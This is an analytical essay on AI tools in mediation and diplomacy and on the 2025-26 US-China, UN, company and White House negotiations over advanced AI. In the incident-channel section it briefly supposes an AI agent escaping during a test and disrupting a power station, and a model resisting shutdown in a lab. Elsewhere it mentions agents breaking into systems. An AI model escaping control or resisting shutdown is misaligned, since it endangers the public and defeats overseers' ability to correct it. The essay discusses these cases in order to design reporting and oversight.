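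The most serious problem was that users rarely checked what their agents had written. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one. Those who complained usually wanted to soften a claim, add a view the agent had left out or replace jargon with plain language. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

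Correcting the profile changes what the agent writes in future, but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. If an agent misunderstands its user, the more opinions it has submitted, the more mistakes there are to find and fix. These errors did little harm on Habermolt because its statements were not binding. An agent voting on a binding rule would need its user's approval first, which would remove much of the convenience.

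### The UN's online dialogues

UN mediators have used AI to consult people whose countries were at war. Their main tool was Remesh, a commercial platform on which a moderator asks hundreds of people an open question at once. Participants type their answers and vote on a sample of other people's. The software uses these votes to estimate how much support each answer has among all participants and within groups such as women or residents of one region. The moderator sees the results within minutes and can ask a follow-up question.

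The UN held a dialogue of this kind with more than 500 Yemenis in 2020. Later that year it used Remesh in Libya, where it gathered the views of thousands of citizens, according to Vaswani in *AI can't broker peace*. Vaswani writes that the tool worked on basic mobile phones and supported local dialects, so it may have included people whom traditional consultations would have missed.

The mediators could learn from the answers and quote them to the negotiators, but the Libyan parties had no duty to follow them. A separate UN-backed forum agreed to hold national elections in December 2021, but these never took place. Whether the dialogues contributed to the agreement or to its failure can't be determined, because the UN had no similar peace process without them for comparison. The results also left out people who had no phone or were afraid to give an opinion on one.

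### Preparing delegations

When UNESCO was drafting its recommendation on the ethics of AI, it invited public comments and received 55,000. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, recalls in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) that her team used AI to combine them. States negotiated the text themselves, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in 2021. The recommendation is not legally binding.

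Ramos would have liked more help tracking where governments stood. During the talks she noticed that Britain and Russia had taken the same position, so she phoned the British to ask whether they were happy about it. A searchable record of each country's past positions could have revealed more such openings. She would also have liked to know what motivated the individual diplomats who were blocking agreement, but recognised that collecting this information would threaten their privacy.

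In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried a more ambitious tool at the UN climate campus in Bonn. The start-up ComplexChaos ran the trial with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. An AI facilitator interviewed the delegates, suggested questions and views they might have overlooked, and combined their answers to help them coordinate their priorities. Climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents, which is a heavy burden for a small delegation.

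The people who run ComplexChaos report on the World Economic Forum's website that about 91% of participants said they gained insights they would otherwise have missed, empathy rose by 35% and coordination took 60% less time. These figures come from feedback after the sessions, and they mention no comparison group. Delegates who had just tried a new tool with its makers may have rated it generously, and the time saved depends on their estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

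The trial does show that working negotiators from several governments were willing to prepare for talks this way, though doing so committed no government to anything. The organisers could have learned more by giving the tool to a random half of the delegations and checking whether their shared priorities appeared in the final texts more often than those of the other half.

### Simulating a peace agreement for Ukraine

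The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, has built tools for exploring a settlement between Russia and Ukraine. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025, researchers gave a language model 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked it to find common features and obstacles, then to draft three agreements.

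The least demanding draft combined an immediate ceasefire with the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine, and gave Ukraine no security guarantees. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between the two countries. Both look like peace treaties, but under the first Russia would give up its gains in return for almost nothing, and under the second Ukraine would rely on its invader for protection. The researchers recommend using such drafts for brainstorming alongside expert judgement, and warn that language models need proper testing and current data to be reliable.

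The second tool, from CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* project, depends less on a language model. The project used AI to help identify 20 possible terms in published peace proposals. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations then scored each term from 0 to 10 for how well it would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how willing each would be to compromise on it. A statistical model adjusted for differences between the experts.

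The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* lets anyone draft an agreement from terms that include NATO membership for Ukraine, limits on its army, the easing of sanctions on Russia and the return of deported children. A chart shows how satisfied each party would be with the draft and marks the level below which that party would probably abandon the talks. If a party's satisfaction falls below that level, the tool can suggest terms that might improve the draft.

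The marked level corresponds to a reservation value, but outsiders estimated it, and Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to mislead them. The experts also scored each term separately, although Ukraine might accept limits on its army only if they came with a credible promise of defence. CSIS itself says peace deals tend to fail because of commitment problems, which satisfaction scores do not measure.

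CSIS later repeated the expert survey with a language model giving the scores. CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* reports that the model's assessments matched the experts' on much of the American plan. Both rated investment in reconstruction as promising, and both rated recognition of Russian control of occupied land and restrictions on Ukraine's army as potential deal-breakers. The model rated the prospects for easing sanctions and returning frozen assets to Russia lower than the experts did. It rated the prospects for demilitarised zones higher and NATO membership as more negotiable.

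Comparing the two methods is useful, but neither can be checked against known correct answers. The experts and the model may agree because the model learned from articles by similar experts. CSIS also reports that the model strongly favored war crimes trials. This may reflect a standard of justice built into the model, whereas the survey was supposed to measure what the parties would accept. The scores are not binding, and CSIS has not reported that either side used the simulator in talks. If the parties sign an agreement, researchers could test how well the scores predicted it by checking whether its terms had scored better than the rejected ones.

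### Tools on diplomats' desks

Foreign ministries already use simpler tools. *AI for Diplomats*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists several at the US State Department, including one that drafts translations for human translators to check and another that estimates each country's risk of mass killings. The center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) adds tools that draft speeches, sort consular emails and analyse video of Security Council debates. Vaswani reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own searchable archive of speeches and transcripts.

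The Belfer Center is also developing tools for negotiation itself. It presented the project, originally called Move37 and now called Computational Statecraft, in New Delhi in February 2026. Charlie Pozniak, a researcher there, divides a negotiator's work into research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves. The planned tools would prepare profiles of the other side, let teams try out strategies against simulated opponents, and transcribe and translate during meetings.

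In the transcript that Digital Watch published, Pozniak argues against simply asking a chatbot for advice. Nobody can easily verify its claims about world politics or see why it recommended a particular clause, and governments have to answer for the treaties they sign. He would combine language models with older methods such as game theory. Those older methods are also hard to apply, because states can change the rules during a negotiation, lie about what they want, and struggle to define success when many parties are involved.

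Belfer Center (2026) announced an April demonstration of software from its *Computational Statecraft* project. The project's page describes its aims and team but gives no results from trials with negotiators. Its negotiating tools are still prototypes by the centre's own standard, which advises diplomats to test a system before using it, including how often it misleads, whether it works equally well across languages and regions, and whether an adversary could manipulate it.

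Some negotiators may not wait for such tests. At a conference in 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev, who has negotiated with the United States over Ukraine, described asking AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then revise it to better reflect Russia's position. The Ukrainian news service TSN's *Спецпосланник Путина раскрыл, как использует ИИ для соглашений и переговоров* reports that he uses AI to prepare for negotiations. But the Romanian report, Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, notes that he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used it in the Ukraine talks.

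Dmitriev was describing an AI delegate that strengthens one side's draft, which is easier to adopt than a mediator because the other side doesn't have to agree to it. The delegate could still influence the talks, since the party that writes the first draft often sets the agenda. Gândul cites a Reuters report that the 28-point American peace plan for Ukraine was based on a Russian document. AI makes it easy for every delegation to bring its own complete draft, and the negotiators would then have to agree on which one to work from.

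## The negotiations about advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

Rival drafts matter only when the parties intend to sign a detailed text. In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies instead made most of their promises about advanced AI in short lists, policy documents and interviews. No published report describes an AI mediator or delegate in any of these talks. Officials may have used such tools privately, as Dmitriev says he does, but people appear to have done the bargaining themselves.

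### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the subject moved into the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry counts a session during the trade consultations of September 2026 as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

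Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each government published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. The table compares these lists and officials' later statements.

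| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Link to global governance | The talks must not lead to it | The UN should have a central role in it |
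| Military AI, after the November summit | Humans must always be involved in military decisions | AI must remain under human control |

Some of the differences are about names. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", a statement that stops short of adopting the term. Accounts also differ on when the talks began. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports a US administration plan for "inaugural" talks in November. But the White House fact sheet refers to the "next" exchange, which fits China's claim that the first had already taken place.

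The disagreement about purpose is more serious. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry called the talks an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone, and wants the UN at the centre of a fairer system of governance. The United States has already announced that it will refuse if China proposes rules for other countries as the next step.

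Neither government's list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Specialists interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested several thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include cases in which an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also pointed out that a government can share only the incidents it knows about, so each would first have to make its own companies report serious ones.

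A government also needs a reason to report an accident. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes during a test and disrupts a Chinese power station. If China mistook this for a deliberate attack, the crisis would do the United States 10 units of harm. Reporting the accident would prevent the mistake but do 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and the loss of technical details the United States would rather keep secret. The United States gains by reporting if it thinks the chance that China would otherwise make the mistake is above 10%. It has much less reason to report an accident that China will probably never notice, such as a model resisting shutdown inside a laboratory, although warnings of that kind might be the most useful for preventing a catastrophe.

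Beijing would also have to believe the call, even though a government that had ordered the attack could also phone to say it was an accident. Logs from the escaped agent would be better evidence, but they might reveal how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information. But China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A trade dispute could similarly disrupt the AI dialogue because it is part of the trade consultations.

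### The November summit

On 10 November, the US Treasury released the prepared text of a speech by Bessent. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and establish the direct channel. Sharing test methods would help prepare for a later agreement, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on capabilities until both sides accept a way of measuring them. Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

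Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the same interview, he said no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

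The two promises differ because the second would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target by itself, if that did not count as a major operation. Neither defines "involvement". If a system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer must approve each one, the officer has six seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

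The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the summit. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and Xinhua's, which reports only that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Compliance would be difficult to verify even with a precise text, because an attack looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it.

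By early December, the two governments had held one session of the dialogue by China's count, agreed to create an incident channel, and reached a spoken understanding on military AI. Reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders but no separate session. Neither government is reported to have put the channel into operation.

Nothing the United States and China agreed limits how fast either country develops AI. Before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results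 of September may be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The negotiators were mainly economic officials. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip maker Nvidia, attended the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. His attendance put Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, closer to the talks than most of the people an AI accident would harm. Congress had no part in the understanding. At least one member, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development altogether.

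### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

Countries left out of the US–China talks can take part in discussions about AI at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. It summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI once a year without recommending particular policies, much as the UN's climate panel does. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and others to discuss the panel's findings. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

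Neither body can inspect a company or limit a training run, and the resolution leaves out military uses of AI. These restrictions made it easy for countries to join. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because no country has a veto in the Assembly. But American companies hold much of the information the panel would need, and the resolution does not oblige them to share it.

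The panel could still make later negotiations easier. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability, their governments would have one less thing to dispute. But its reports must rely largely on published evidence, so they cannot show how far ahead an unreleased model is or what delay a government would accept.

Representation at the UN is also uneven. Each country has one vote, so a small state has as much formal influence as India, and citizens whose government ignores them have none. Small delegations stand to gain the most from AI tools that summarise documents and track other countries' positions, like those that African climate negotiators tried in Bonn. Such help would not change the American position. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, VOA reported.

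### Promises between companies

A company can bind itself without waiting for governments, but its promise may depend on what competitors do. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

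The change is understandable as a response to competition, but it would not work well as an industry-wide rule. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to pause only while at least four months ahead of the other. At most one of them would ever have to pause. If Alder leads by two months, neither has to, however dangerous both firms' models are. If Alder leads by six months and Birch keeps going, Alder can pause for two months before its lead falls to four and its promise lapses.

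Under a reciprocal promise, each firm would pause for as long as the other did, so both could stop even when they were level, and neither would fall behind by keeping its word. But each would need to know whether the other had really stopped, and both would keep racing if neither expected the other to pause. Anthropic's condition has an information problem too, because the company has to estimate its lead over rivals whose newest models it cannot see. It also judges for itself whether the lead is significant.

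Employees took up the question of speed in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter cannot commit their employers, but employees could help with verification, because they may know about a training run that no outsider has detected. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for this reason. To help in this way, employees would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidential information.

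Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would give outsiders some of the same knowledge. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, also endorsed Amodei's argument. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. In November, however, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of superintelligence and called for researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA.

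An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the schedule of a company's computing cluster and see whether a large training run was under way. This would help the evaluator check Anthropic's delay of its next model and its compliance with its 14-day rule. Outsiders now largely have to take the company's word for both. The evaluator could still miss a project that most employees did not know about, or one that ran in another company's data centre.

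Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is only partly helpful. Bank supervisors have legal powers to demand records and order changes, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has only the powers the company grants and could lose them in a dispute. Close contact can also weaken supervision. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reported to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Evaluators would be more independent if a public body appointed and paid them, and if they could report a breach without the company's permission.

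### What competition law allows

Even companies that trust one another may break the law by agreeing to slow down. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. A joint pause in training resembles a limit on output because it delays products that customers would have bought.

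Antitrust authorities have already brought cases against companies accused of agreeing to slow down a technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Both cases concerned technology that would have protected the public, so AI firms that agreed to pause for safety would have a better argument, but they could not count on winning. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Court held that defending a restriction on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous conflicts with the basic policy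 of antitrust law.

| What the companies do | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| One company decides alone to pause | Low |
| Companies jointly ask the government to impose limits | Low, because the law protects petitions to the government |
| Companies agree on safety tests or reporting standards | Moderate, depending on the effect on competition |
| Companies agree how long to delay training or release | High without government authorisation |

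Reciprocal promises fall awkwardly between the first and last rows. A company that publicly announces it will pause if its rivals do could appear to be inviting them to collude. An embedded evaluator who works at two companies could also carry commercial secrets from one to the other. A confidential intermediary that reported only whether each company had kept its promise would reduce that danger, but the promise itself could still be illegal.

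The government can remove much of the risk. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. An American exemption would not bind European regulators. European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but the companies would have to prove that the restriction was necessary.

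### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, jointly promising the government that they would strengthen their internal controls, appoint external auditors and make a committee of each company's board responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for breaking it.

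In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord's main deadlines had not yet passed when officials met the signatories in December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have complied.

The auditors could make some promises easier to check, provided they have enough access and the companies cannot replace them after a critical report. But they would check a company's controls, and a company with excellent controls could still train a more dangerous model as quickly as it liked. The accord's reported terms do not set a common pace for AI development, which probably helped attract all six signatories, including Meta. Barrett found the same trade-off between strength and membership in environmental treaties.

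A company that broke its word would mainly risk its reputation. The government could also refuse to buy from it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and this power might cover a company that falsely claimed in public to have complied, but a company that openly withdrew would not be deceiving anyone. The president could lose interest in the accord, and neither Congress nor the public has approved its terms.

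### Which obstacles AI tools could have eased

Hidden information hampered all of these negotiations, but it was not always the main reason for the weak results. For each negotiation, the table gives the obstacle that seems to have mattered most and the most useful thing an AI tool could have done about any of the obstacles.

| Case | Main obstacle | Where a tool might have helped |
|---|---|---|
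| US–China talks | Neither side can bind itself | Comparing definitions of an incident and checking logs confidentially |
| UN dialogue and panel | The United States opposes UN governance of AI | Helping small delegations follow the talks |
| Company promises | Rivals may not slow down | Checking leads and pauses without revealing models |
| White House accord | No penalty for breaking it | Monitoring internal controls continuously |

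The best opportunity for AI mediation was probably the wording of the incident channel. An AI mediator could have asked each government privately how it would classify 50 possible accidents, from a leaked password to a disabled hospital, and shown both sides only the cases on which they agreed. Mediators have done similar work well in experiments, and a mistake would have done little harm because officials could correct the list. Trusted execution environments might later let both governments examine an agent's logs without copying them, although current prototypes are not secure enough for records that an intelligence agency wants.

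A mediator could also have searched for trades. China wants better chips, and the United States would need to inspect Chinese data centres before it could rely on a limit there. Trading chips for inspections might look attractive in a simulation. But Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the United States may be unwilling to sell those chips, whatever China offered in return.

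More precise wording can make it harder for negotiators to agree. Trump and Xi could each endorse human control of AI partly because they did not have to define it. If a mediator had asked whether the promise covered a single drone, they might have agreed on nothing. But the vagueness postpones the harder argument over what human control means. When one army accuses the other of letting a machine decide, the two governments will have no common text to consult.

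AI tools could have helped least with who had a say in the negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public about how their models should behave, and the American and Chinese governments could have used similar software to ask their citizens what kind of pause they would accept. Neither government is reported to have done so. The negotiators would have learned from a survey which terms the public disliked, but only the governments could have given the public a vote.
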